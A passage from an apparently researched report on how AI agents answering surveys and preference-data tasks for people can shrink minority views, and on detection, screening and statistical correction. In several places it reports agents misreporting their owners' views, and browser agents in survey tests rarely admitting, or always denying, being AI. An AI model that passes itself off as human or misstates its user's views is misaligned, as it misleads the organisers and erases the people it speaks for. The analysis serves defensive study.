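A 45 per cent minority thus kept some influence over the chatbot's default answers, while a 25 per cent minority had almost none. If the pattern holds for people's real preferences, delegation could harm large minorities most. Suppose 44 per cent of people delegated to agents that always gave the typical answer. A 45 per cent minority would then appear as 25 per cent and could lose almost all its influence. Halving the apparent size of a 25 per cent minority might change very little, because it had almost no influence to begin with.

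One reason for caution is that the disagreement was artificial. Each question had one label, and the dissenting labels were scattered at random, so the reward model could learn the majority's general rule and treat the rest as mistakes. Real dissenters may be more consistent. The measure also counts a question as lost once the majority's answer becomes more likely, so it doesn't show how often the other answer still appeared. And the experiment used only one training run per setting.

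Dierking and colleagues also found that one-sided training can affect people who say exactly what they want. Before training, Llama 3.1 could follow instructions to answer from either side on 88 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. After training directly on one side's answers, it could do so on fewer than 1 per cent. The effect was smaller when the model wrote answers in its own words, which still leaned towards the requested side on average. A short round of extra training in recognising which answer fitted which view raised the multiple-choice figure to 95 per cent and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

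That is an extreme case, since the training data contained no dissent. But it suggests that developers can't rely on steering to recover a view that has disappeared from the data.

### Pooling people loses minorities without any agents

Some of the loss occurs because developers combine everyone's clicks without recording who made them or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

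Suppose that 80 students each lose 1 point from reading an irrelevant paragraph, while 20 each gain 30 points from learning about the grant. Including the paragraph helps students by 5.2 points on average, but 80 of the 100 click the answer without it. A click records which answer a student prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always identify which answers are best on average.

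They also prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. If annotators see every pair of answers equally often, an answer's rank depends on the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This rule can help a large minority, whose votes may lift a compromise above the majority's favourite.

For example, 55 of 100 annotators might rank a balanced answer first, a cautious verdict second and a blunt verdict third, while the other 45 rank the cautious verdict first, the blunt one second and the balanced answer last. The cautious verdict comes top with 72.5 per cent of its comparisons, because it gets 45 votes out of 100 against the balanced answer and all 100 against the blunt verdict. The balanced answer wins 55 per cent of its comparisons.

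If half the annotators on each side delegate to agents that copy the majority's ranking, the balanced answer wins 77.5 per cent of its comparisons and overtakes the cautious verdict, which wins about 61 per cent. With only two answers, agents like these would widen the gap but leave the same answer on top, whereas with three they can deprive a minority of a compromise it would otherwise have won.

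Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An agent could misreport more consistently than a tired person, which might help or hurt a minority depending on whether its members or other people thought of the strategy first.

A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), tries to measure how much people lose when their preferences are pooled. It describes a reward model as representing a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's clicks. It compares how well people do on average under a training method with how well they could have done if the developer had known exactly what each person valued. In the worst case, the loss under standard training grows at least exponentially as people's choices follow their preferences more closely. An alternative method looks for the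 mix of answers that does best against its strongest rival, and its worst-case loss grows only roughly in proportion to how closely choices follow preferences.

These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko and colleagues with the standard method described in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner". But a method can be good for people on average and still leave out a small group.

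A developer also can't always tell from the comparisons how large a minority was. Suppose that each of three answers wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the others. This happens if every ranking is equally common, in which case the second answer is the favourite of a third of people. It also happens if half the people rank the answers one, two, three and the other half rank them three, two, one, in which case the second answer is nobody's favourite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that this limit is general, and that no method using only such comparisons can guarantee every group influence in proportion to its size. A developer would also see little sign in these totals that agents had changed a group's size.

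Some developers take a majority vote among a few annotators, which shrinks the minority's share of the data before training begins. If three people label each item and each has a 20 per cent chance of holding the minority view, that view becomes the final label for only 10.4 per cent of items. If delegation has already cut the chance to 10 per cent, the figure falls to 2.8 per cent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that, in a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, this kind of vote makes models overconfident on the posts where people disagree. The paper suggests that reward models may have the same problem but doesn't test them, and three labels per post are too few to tell real disagreement from a misreading.

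A model can also lose variety in its answers before it learns from preference data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that went through the same three stages of training. The version that reasons before answering lost most of its variety in the first stage, when it learned from example answers, while the other lost most in the later preference stage. For a model like the first, even perfectly faithful preference data might come too late to make much difference.

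### When agents run on the last model

The calculation so far treats the agents' errors as fixed. But an agent may run on a recent chatbot, and its answers could help train the next one. If training makes a chatbot less likely to give the minority's answer, agents that run on it could also give that answer less often, and the next chatbot could learn from them.

This version again has a 20 per cent minority, with a power of 2. Everybody answers for themselves in the first round, and half of all answers are delegated after that. The agents have no information about their owners and give the minority's answer as often as the previous chatbot did.

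| Round | Recorded minority share | How often the new chatbot gives the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First, people only | 20% | 5.9% |
| Second | 12.9% | 2.2% |
| Third | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| Fourth | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Eventually | 10.7% | 1.4% |

Most of the fall in the minority's recorded share comes in the second round, and after that the share settles. It can't fall below 10 per cent, because the people who answer for themselves contribute that much in every round. If everybody delegated, there would be no such minimum, and the chatbot would give the minority's answer 5.9 per cent of the time, then 0.4 per cent, then about 0.0015 per cent. Better agents raise the minimum, and if half of them knew their owners' views and reported them correctly, the recorded share would settle near 15.9 per cent.

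With heavier delegation, the loop can also turn an even split into a lopsided one. Suppose people are split 50 to 50 on a question, but one side happens to get 49 per cent of the first round's answers. If 80 per cent of people then delegate, that side's recorded share falls to about 12 per cent after ten more rounds and settles near 11. At least with a power of 2, the imbalance grows only if more than half of people delegate. Otherwise, the share returns to 50 per cent.

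*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast in a more general setting. A model produces several candidate outputs, users pick the ones they like, and the developer trains the next version on those picks. If the developer trains only on those picks, an output that starts with a big enough advantage eventually crowds out all the others. If every round also includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system ends up in the same state wherever it started.

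In the loop above, people's own answers serve as that outside source. The match isn't exact, because Wei and colleagues study real choices among a model's outputs, not choices an agent makes for someone. In their study, users' tastes also drift towards whatever the model produces. If that happened here, the floor would fall, because some of the people who answer for themselves would come to agree with the chatbot.

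There is limited evidence of such drift. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the variety of ideas in a large collection of real chatbot conversations fell around the release of new model versions. It concludes that this partially supports the hypothesis. The variety may also have fallen because people started using the newer versions for different things.

Using agents from several companies wouldn't necessarily break the loop. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that learn from each other's outputs as well as their own. They prove that the two models stabilize if each gets enough real data in every round. But having people select more of one model's training data can make alignment worse in this setup, even though it always helps a model that learns only from itself.

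Research on model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated data, seems more reassuring. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the original data and add generated data to it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes other work in which adding fresh real data in each training round prevented collapse.

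Keeping old answers would help less with delegation. If the developer in the example pooled every round, the minority's share would be 14.1 per cent by the fourth round instead of 10.8. It would still fall slowly to 10.7 per cent, because each new batch of delegated answers would favour the majority. Fresh human answers determine how low the share can fall, but in research on model collapse the developer usually knows which data is real. Delegated answers arrive under real people's names, so a developer may not know how much of each new batch came from people.

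## Can organisers keep agents out, or find them?

Organisers can make it hard for one person to pose as thousands. It is much harder to stop a real participant from letting an agent answer for her, or to detect this afterwards without also excluding people who answered for themselves.

### Proof that a real person holds the account

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person, without revealing who she is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system could work. An issuer, such as a government, checks a document or meets the person, confirms that it hasn't already given her a credential, and issues one. When she joins a consultation, her device proves mathematically that she holds a valid credential and hasn't yet used it there. The organiser never sees the credential, and neither the organiser nor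 the issuer can trace where else she uses it.

Allowing only one response per credential would stop most fabricated responses. In 2017, a US consultation on repealing net neutrality rules received nearly 18 million comments from bots. Under this limit, whoever sent them would have needed credentials from millions of people. Adler and colleagues also mention alignment assemblies as a case where organisers need to keep out invented participants.

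However, the limit doesn't guarantee one entry per person. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single body decides who can take part. Someone with credentials from three issuers could then enter three times if the organiser accepted all three. To ensure only one entry per person, the organiser would have to pick a single issuer and exclude everyone without its credential.

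A credential also can't show who chose the answers. Adler and colleagues accept that people can hand their verified accounts to an AI, and that a website may struggle to notice. One sign they suggest is an account that is active at all hours, but that wouldn't show up in a twenty-minute consultation.

World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, is the best-known system so far. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up, only about 1.1 million of them in North America. Each company that uses World decides whether to require a selfie, a government document or an iris scan. According to Quartz, a verified person can register one or more AI agents under her World ID. A website's operator could then tell that a real person was behind an agent, but not whether she had read the question.

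World is also working with two software companies on tools to confirm that a person approved particular actions by an AI system. That comes closer to what an organiser needs, although people can approve things without reading them. Simpler checks, such as passkeys, which let people sign in with a device instead of a password, establish even less. Biometric Update quotes Reddit as saying that passkeys show only that "a human probably did something".

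Governments are moving slowly. EU countries had until 24 December 2026 to offer residents a digital identity wallet, an app that could support similar proofs. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so by September. A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said practically no country would meet the deadline.

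Identity checks can also remove minority views. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues warn that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Some people may also fear that others will trace their opinions back to them, even if the system prevents this, and people with unpopular opinions have the most reason to worry.

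### Random recruitment and supervised sessions

Many survey websites let anyone sign up, but the Pew Research Center picks home addresses at random and invites people by letter. Pew's *Q&A* explains that this reduces how much a cheater can earn. On an open site, someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and gets $11 for each on average, so an agent could earn her about $22 a month.

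That is a strong argument against large-scale fraud but a weaker one against delegation, which needs only one agent per person. The tired store manager in Miami wanted to finish a survey, not make $30,000. Random recruitment is also expensive. Pew sends the letters and also lets people answer by phone, because some groups are reluctant to take surveys online.

The strongest evidence that people are answering for themselves comes from watching them do it in person, on a device the organiser provides. A video call is weaker evidence because AI can imitate faces and voices, but a live group discussion should still be harder to delegate to an agent than a form.

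Supervised sessions cost more per person and usually have to be small, which makes minorities harder to count. Suppose that 10 per cent of people hold a view. A random sample of 150 people in a room would typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points in either direction. An online sample of 2,000 would typically be off by 0.7 points if everyone answered for themselves. If some people used agents that always gave the typical answer, that would also lower the online figure, but it would still be more accurate than the supervised one until agents gave about 24 per cent of the answers.

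At the rates of delegation estimated for early 2026, in-person meetings are therefore a poor way to measure the size of a minority, though they may work well for hearing its members' reasons if those members can travel and take time off.

### Looking for agents in the data

In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon calls detection "a solvable problem", citing the trial in which the check from his company, Prolific, made no mistakes. A newer test, mostly of checks available to any researcher, is less reassuring.

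*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, each combining a language model with software that operates a browser. Each agent took the same survey 40 times in early 2026. The paper compared the results with those of 3,242 Americans who had taken the survey on Prolific a few months earlier. The survey asked respondents for five words or phrases they associated with AI, several ratings, and a written explanation of how much they knew about AI.

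Nine agents faced 18 checks, including automated bot scores, hidden traps, logs of copying and pasting, timing, and a direct question about AI use. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check caught all nine. Some checks caught certain agents in all 40 runs but never caught others. A commercial service that blocks automated traffic stopped none of the nine, although it had stopped another agent in a pilot. The agents rarely admitted to being AI.

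The agents were cheap, which counts against Gordon's other argument, that survey fraud doesn't pay. Three of them ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of the electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The human participants had received £0.75 each. The agents' costs don't include the computer or the time needed to set them up.

Written answers separated agents from people best. Rilla and colleagues represented the meaning of each text as 1,024 numbers and measured the distance between the average person and the average agent:

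D = √( Σ (μ_H − μ_A)² / σ² )

Here μ_H and μ_A are the human and agent averages for one of the 1,024 numbers, σ² is that number's variance, and the sum runs over all of them. The median distance was about 16 for fully commercial agents and 21 for fully open ones, far greater than for ratings or timing.

That contrast comes partly from the formula. A rating is a single number, while the writing is compared across 1,024 numbers, so many small differences add up to a large distance. A distance of 16 means a typical difference of half a standard deviation for each number, since 16 / √1024 = 0.5. By chance alone, the average of 40 randomly chosen people would be about 5 away from the overall human average. The agents' writing did differ from people's, but by less than the raw distances suggest. Averages also can't show how many people a filter based on writing would wrongly flag.

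Clicks don't provide this clue. Organisers could also ask for written reasons, as OpenAI did in its 2025 consultation. But a filter might then also remove people who chose an answer themselves and had a chatbot tidy up the explanation.

An earlier test suggests that organisers might also detect agents by how little their answers vary. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (Martherus, Podkul and colleagues, 2025), Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, completed a survey 100 times. It passed every attention check and always said it was human. But over 80 per cent of the postcodes it gave were one of three in Los Angeles and New York, and when naming a favourite ice cream it nearly always chose a common flavour such as vanilla or chocolate.

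This looks like typical-answer bias in a working browser agent, though Operator had no real owner whose tastes it could misreport. An organiser who saw an unusual number of respondents favouring vanilla might infer that agents were present, but couldn't tell from that number which of those respondents were agents.

### Who gets flagged by mistake?

Suppose 1,000 people respond to a consultation and 1 per cent of them use agents. Suppose also that a check catches every agent but wrongly flags 2.4 per cent of people, the share who failed tests for agents when they took them in person. It would flag all 10 agents and about 24 of the 990 people who answered for themselves, so about seven in ten of those flagged would be genuine respondents. Even if the check wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of people, it would flag about as many people as agents.

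Using several checks catches more agents but can also wrongly remove more people. If an organiser used five unrelated checks, each with a 2.4 per cent false-alarm rate, and removed anyone who failed any of them, about 11 per cent of real people would be removed. Requiring two failures would cut that to about 0.5 per cent, but agents that failed only one check would stay.

The damage to a minority depends on who is wrongly flagged. Suppose 50 of the 990 people hold an uncommon view, and the check flags 12 per cent of them but only 1.9 per cent of everyone else, which is still about 24 people in total. Deleting all the flagged answers would lower the minority's share from 5.05 to 4.55 per cent. Keeping all ten agents would lower it only to 5 per cent, even if they always gave the typical answer, so in this example deleting the flagged answers harms the minority far more than keeping the agents.

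There is little evidence about who gets flagged. The real people behind the suspected bots that CloudResearch studied often had poor English. People who write in unusual ways may also be flagged by mistake. When the Pew Research Center sorted written survey answers, it treated an overly formal style as one sign of "probable AI", but some people learn that style at school or use it in a second language.

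Assistive software could cause false alarms too. Someone who dictates her answers leaves a different typing record from someone who uses a keyboard. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind person, may read out a trap that sighted people can't see. Respondent, a company that recruits people for research, says 120,000 of its 4.3 million panel members use assistive technology. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would include about 28 people who use it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often checks for AI agents wrongly flag them.

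### When screening makes a survey worse

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of screening 11,114 people who took an online survey for Pew in November 2024. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. The second, an automated system from CloudResearch, asked a few short questions and checked people's devices. The third asked for a name and address, and removed anyone it couldn't match to a national file of registered voters.

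The table shows three signs of poor data. The order effect is how many percentage points an answer gained from appearing first in the list.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated system | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About the same as with no screening |
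| Average order effect | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Matching people to the voter file made the data worse because it removed many good respondents. Only 49 per cent agreed to give their name and address. Of those who refused, 3 per cent said "yes" to at least ten questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Some insincere respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

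People who won't give a stranger their home address may well be the ones who want AI companies to collect less data. If a consultation about AI required an address, it would exclude many of them, and the organiser might then report that few people cared about privacy.

Demographic patterns in who gets flagged are harder to interpret. Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than White respondents, and the automated system flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents falsely claiming to be Hispanic, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. That is plausible, but if the checks also wrongly flagged genuine Hispanic respondents, it would be hard to tell those people from the false claimants.

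Screening improved the data but didn't always make the results more accurate. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about two points. After screening, Harris led by between three and seven points, which was further from the actual result. Genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, and insincere ones had hidden this by disproportionately saying they had voted for Trump.

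Only about 1 per cent of written answers in this survey looked like AI, so most of the problem respondents were probably careless or dishonest people. The results are therefore more useful for understanding the risks of screening than for learning how to catch agents. Trap questions worked well here, but Operator passed similar ones every time.

### Asking people not to use AI

A polite request costs almost nothing and, as Xu and Malkin's tests suggest, may deter some people and some commercial agents.

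There is less evidence on whether shorter surveys or higher pay reduce delegation. Survey length made no clear difference in the same tests, and nobody seems to have tested pay. In theory, people delegate if the effort they save is worth more to them than the pay they risk losing plus the value they place on answering for themselves.

Suppose a form pays a participant $10, using an agent would save her effort worth $3, and she values giving her own opinion at $1.50. If she has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and losing her pay, she expects to lose $1 by delegating. She delegates, because the $3 she saves is more than the $2.50 she expects to give up in total. Doubling the pay would raise the expected loss to $2 and change her mind, but higher pay would make no difference if the organiser couldn't detect agents. Halving the length of the form for the same pay would cut the effort saved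 to $1.50, so she would gain nothing by delegating even if nobody was checking.

The main objection to a ban is that some people need help to express their thoughts. This was the most common reason for using AI in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey. A dyslexic person who obeys the ban may write less or give up, while someone who ignores it can still send an agent. A ban could therefore remove mostly assisted answers, in which people usually keep their own position, and leave many of the answers that people delegate to agents.

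Organisers can reduce this harm by offering help themselves, such as a translator or a phone interview. They can also let people use AI to word an answer but not to choose one. That rule is hard to enforce, but honest people will know what the organiser wants from them. Strict bans are easier to justify for paid annotators than for citizens in a public consultation. A developer pays annotators for their own judgement and can replace one who needs an agent to supply it, but a consultation can't replace a citizen.

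## How could delegated answers be used without erasing minorities?

An organiser who can't keep agents out of a consultation could let people use them openly. People would have less reason to hide their agents, and the organiser would know which answers to check. With enough checking, the organiser could estimate the true size of a minority even if many agents had misreported its members' views. Identifying those members is harder, and some ways of combining answers require it.

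### A design for declared delegation

A consultation that allows agents could work like this:

1. Participants label each answer as their own, their own with AI help, or their agent's.
2. The agent asks its owner when it doesn't know her view.
3. The owner reads the agent's answers and confirms or corrects them.
4. The organiser picks some owners at random and has them answer the same questions unaided.

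Researchers have tested parts of this, but nobody seems to have tried the whole design in a real consultation.

Labels are easy to add, but they depend on participants being honest. A participant who expects the organiser to discard agents' answers will claim her agent's answers as her own, so the organiser should promise in advance to count every agent's owner once. Undeclared agents would still be hard to detect. The label should also record which model the agent used, since agents on the same model may share errors. Existing tools may need changes to store this information. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes the files that the voting tool Polis exports, and the votes file has fields only for the time, the voter, the statement and the vote.

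For the second step, an agent should ask its owner whenever it has no evidence of their view on the subject, however common one answer is. This is better than asking only when the agent isn't confident, which fails people with rare views. Suppose 5 per cent of people hold a view and an agent has no information about its owner. It can be 95 per cent confident that its owner holds the majority view, so it never asks. If every agent works this way, they misreport everyone in the minority.

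Organisers should probably state the rule explicitly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission or information, or refuse. Every model asked less often when it had to carry out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action, but the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly. The benchmark covers actions such as sending emails and making purchases, so agents that report opinions may behave differently.

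Letting agents judge how well they know their users looks risky. Agents on Habermolt were supposed to join a discussion on their own only if they judged that they knew enough about the user, but their opinions were still more alike than those based on interviews.

Questions also take up the time the owner was trying to save. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats questions from several agents as competing for one person's limited attention, with separate penalties for interrupting her, getting an answer and waiting. Someone who delegates a form with 40 statements won't want 40 questions. Her agent could ask about one statement from each group of related ones and infer the rest. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* offers some support for this. Models' predictions of poll results improved most when the models had seen the real result for a closely related question, such as another politician's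 popularity. The strongest models' squared error fell by more than four-fifths. Those results were for whole populations, though, and one person's answers may be harder to infer from each other.

The third step gives owners control, which people seem to want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggests letting users hand over the work while setting points at which they must approve it. But few people may check what their agents write. Suppose agents reported half of minority owners' views correctly, and the owners whose views were misreported corrected their agents as rarely as Habermolt's users did (8 in 91). Corrections would then raise the share reported correctly to only about 54 per cent. This estimate may be too low, because some of the other 83 Habermolt users were presumably happy with what their agents had written.

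Low and colleagues suggest prompting people to review their agent's answers while they are already on the site. They also suggest asking anyone who changes an answer whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their mind. Without that question, an organiser could mistake ordinary changes of opinion for agents' errors.

A tired owner can press "confirm" without reading, so the organiser can't use confirmed answers to measure how accurate agents are. The fourth step, the audit, is meant to measure this. Owners in the audit shouldn't see their agents' answers before giving their own, and the organiser should choose these owners only after the agents have finished, so that nobody can prepare. Phone calls or supervised sessions would make it harder for owners to use an agent for the audit too. They cost too much for 10,000 people but may be affordable for 500.

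### Correcting the total

Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question for everyone, and a share a of them report the minority view. In the earlier model of loss, s was the chance that a minority owner's agent reports the minority view, and f the chance that a majority owner's agent does so by mistake. If m is the true minority share, then a = sm + f(1 − m). Solving for m gives:

m = (a − f) / (s − f)

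If a is 14 per cent, s is 0.5 and f is 0.05, the true share is 0.09 / 0.45, or 20 per cent. If s equals f, the agents give the minority answer equally often whatever their owners prefer. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and nobody can recover the true share from the agents' answers.

The formula's result becomes unreliable well before s and f are equal, because any error in a is divided by s − f. An error of one percentage point in a becomes 2.2 points when s − f is 0.45, and 20 points when it is 0.05.

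The organiser also has to estimate s and f. Suppose an audit of 500 owners finds 100 who hold the minority view. Estimates of s and f from so few people are rough, and even with 10,000 agents' answers, the corrected share would typically be off by about 3 percentage points. With an audit of this size, using only the 500 owners' own answers would be more accurate, with a typical error of 1.8 points.

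It could still be useful if a much larger test had measured s and f accurately for the same agents and similar questions. But using values from another test is risky because agents know more about some subjects than others. If s were 0.4 here, the true share would be 25.7 per cent, but the organiser would report 20 per cent.

### Using the audit directly

Prediction-powered inference is a better way to use the same audit. It starts with the agents' average and adds the average gap between people and their agents in the audited group:

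estimate = average agent answer + average of (owner's answer − agent's answer)

Suppose 10,000 owners let agents answer for them. Another 500, chosen at random from the same pool, have agents too, but also answer for themselves. Of these 500, 100 hold the minority view. Agents report that view for 50 of them, and wrongly for 20 of the other 400. So 70 agents (14 per cent) report the view, while 100 owners (20 per cent) hold it. If 14 per cent of the other 10,000 agents also report it, adding the 6-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 20 per cent.

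*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains that biased predictions don't bias the result, because the audited answers are used to measure and remove the bias. The method works even if s equals f, because the audited owners supply the missing information even though the agents add none.

How much they add in other cases depends on the variance of the estimate. If Y is an owner's answer, A is her agent's, N is the number of agents outside the audit and n is the number of audited owners, then:

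variance ≈ Var(A) / N + Var(Y − A) / n

In the example, Var(A) is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. Agents and owners disagree 14 per cent of the time and the average gap is 0.06, so Var(Y − A) is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.1204 / 10,000 + 0.1364 / 500, or about 0.000285. A single person's answer has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the estimate is as precise as about 560 human answers (0.16 / 0.000285).

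The organiser can make the estimate more precise by multiplying the agents' answers by a weight in both parts of the estimate. The best weight here is about 0.57, which makes the estimate as precise as one based on about 670 human answers. The margin of error is 3.5 points with the 500 audited answers alone, 3.3 when the agents' answers are added without a weight, and 3.0 when they are weighted.

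The 10,000 agent answers add only as much precision as asking 60 to 170 more people. If the agents were right for 90 per cent of minority owners and 98 per cent of majority owners, the same audit with the best weight would be as precise as about 2,000 human answers. If the agents instead gave the minority answer for 14 per cent of owners, chosen at random, the best weight would be zero, and using them at full weight would be like throwing away 220 of the 500 audited answers.

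Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys. Statistical models trained on people's answers made the results as precise as those of surveys about 7 to 12 per cent larger. The best language models gave a gain equivalent to less than 3 per cent more respondents, but they had only demographic details, and an agent may know more. Still, if agents were no better than Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which explained about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers, using them with 500 audited answers would give about the same precision as 520 audited answers alone.

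A second model can't replace the audit. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compares models' predictions of survey results with random samples of real people. On new polls, individual models were as accurate as samples of 7 to 49 people. All sixteen combined were only as accurate as a sample of 50, because they mostly made the same errors. On older surveys, when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

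### Who is in the audit?

The correction may be wrong if the owners who agree to be audited differ from those who refuse. People who delegate to save time may not want to take an audit call. Suppose the minority's true share is 20 per cent and half of the owners invited refuse. Agents understate the minority by 3 points among owners who take part and by 9 points among those who refuse, so the agents' answers put it at 14 per cent overall. The organiser, who sees only the 3-point error, would add 3 points and report 17 per cent. Paying people well for the audit, and telling them about it when they sign up, might reduce the problem.

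An audit measures the views of small groups less precisely. An audit of 500 people would include about 25 from a group that makes up 5 per cent of participants. If a fifth of that group holds some view, the audit alone would measure that share with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Auditing more people from small groups would help, as long as the organiser weights their answers down in the overall total. This works for groups the organiser can identify in advance, such as age groups, but people who hold an uncommon view may share no other trait that identifies them.

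How much human data is enough depends on the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup matters, so *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal figure. An organiser with many questions must also decide how many audited answers to collect for each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) looks at how to divide a fixed number of human answers between questions before collecting any.

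### Giving some agents more weight

Another way to match human data is to change how much each agent counts. Wang, Khoo and Wang tried this with invented survey respondents in *Prompts to Proxies* (2026, first released in 2025). For each survey, a language model created up to 300 respondents, concentrating on the kinds whose answers varied most, and each respondent answered the survey. The researchers then used regression to choose a small set of respondents and weight them so that their combined answers matched real people's results on most of the questions. They tested the weights on the remaining questions.

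Across 14 US surveys, the average squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.026 for the best simpler method. Much of the accuracy came from the weights. On one survey, counting the characters equally raised the error from 0.010 to 0.025. But an error of 0.014 means the estimated share for each answer was off by roughly 12 percentage points, which could make a 20 per cent minority look like 8 or 32 per cent. The error was higher for Hong Kong, at 0.024, and largest on questions where people there differed most from Americans.

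This weighting method suits simulated populations better than real owners. If a consultation tripled one owner's weight and ignored another's to make the totals fit, people would no longer have an equal say. Weighting also can't recover an answer that no agent gives. The researchers say that their agents shouldn't replace people in critical policymaking.

### Polis's group score

A corrected total doesn't show whose answers were wrong. If an audit raises the estimate of a minority's share from 14 to 20 per cent, the organiser still doesn't know which of the 10,000 unaudited owners hold the view. This may not matter much for a reward model, because a developer could train on the corrected share. The majority's answer would then lead by 1.4 points instead of 1.8. But the developer would need audited answers to each comparison, or at least to each kind of comparison. The problem is bigger for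 Polis, because it groups people by their individual votes.

Anthropic's experiment used Polis's group score to choose principles. The score is the product of the groups' rates of agreement. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, Polis estimates each group's rate as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme score.

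Suppose 90 of 100 people in one group agree with a statement, but only 2 of 10 in another. The score is (91/102) × (3/12), or about 0.22. Eight people can therefore hold back a statement that 84 per cent of participants support. Now suppose all ten people in the small group delegate, and their agents all agree with the statement:

| The small group's votes | Overall agreement | Polis score |
|---|---|---|
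| Its members vote for themselves | 84% | 0.22 |
| Agents all agree, and the groups stay separate | 91% | 0.82 |
| Agents all agree, and the groups merge | 91% | 0.90 |

If the agents also gave typical answers to the other statements, nothing would distinguish the ten from everyone else, and the groups might merge. Gelauff notes that Polis's software looks for between two and five groups, so it would probably split the 110 people along some other line. That would also give a score of about 0.8 if both new groups were large and equally keen. In each case the statement would pass the cut-off of 0.723 from Anthropic's experiment, because no rule can account for the eight objections that nobody recorded.

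The groups Polis finds are fragile even without agents. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the groups for 112 of them from the final votes. In 42 of those 112, the number of groups differed from what Polis had reported, partly because Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, also object to relying on one set of groups. Remesh, a similar platform, needs fixed groups too, though it uses the lowest agreement rate in any group instead of multiplying the rates. Blair and colleagues propose dividing people by whether they agree with each of the other statements, then averaging a score over all these divisions. In their experiments, this was much more robust to missing votes than Polis's method. Wrong votes from agents are a different problem, because they look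 the same as real votes.

Agents could also affect which statements people see. Polis prioritises statements partly by earlier votes, although a bug switched this off between March 2025 and July 2026. After ten votes, a statement that everybody agreed with gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal one that everybody disagreed with. Gelauff adds that a few early passes can keep a statement out of sight for a long time. If agents pass whenever they are unsure, they could hide a minority's statement before its supporters arrive. Organisers could prevent this by leaving unconfirmed agent votes out of the priority calculation.

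### Giving each group its share of the list

Consultations often end with a short list of statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) points out that choosing the most popular ones can leave out almost half the participants. If 51 per cent agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, every statement on the list can come from the first set.

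Proportional rules avoid erasing minorities. One common standard is justified representation. When n people choose k statements, if a group of at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, the final list must include something that at least one of them approves of. With 100 people and five places, this protects any 20 people who approve of the same statement.

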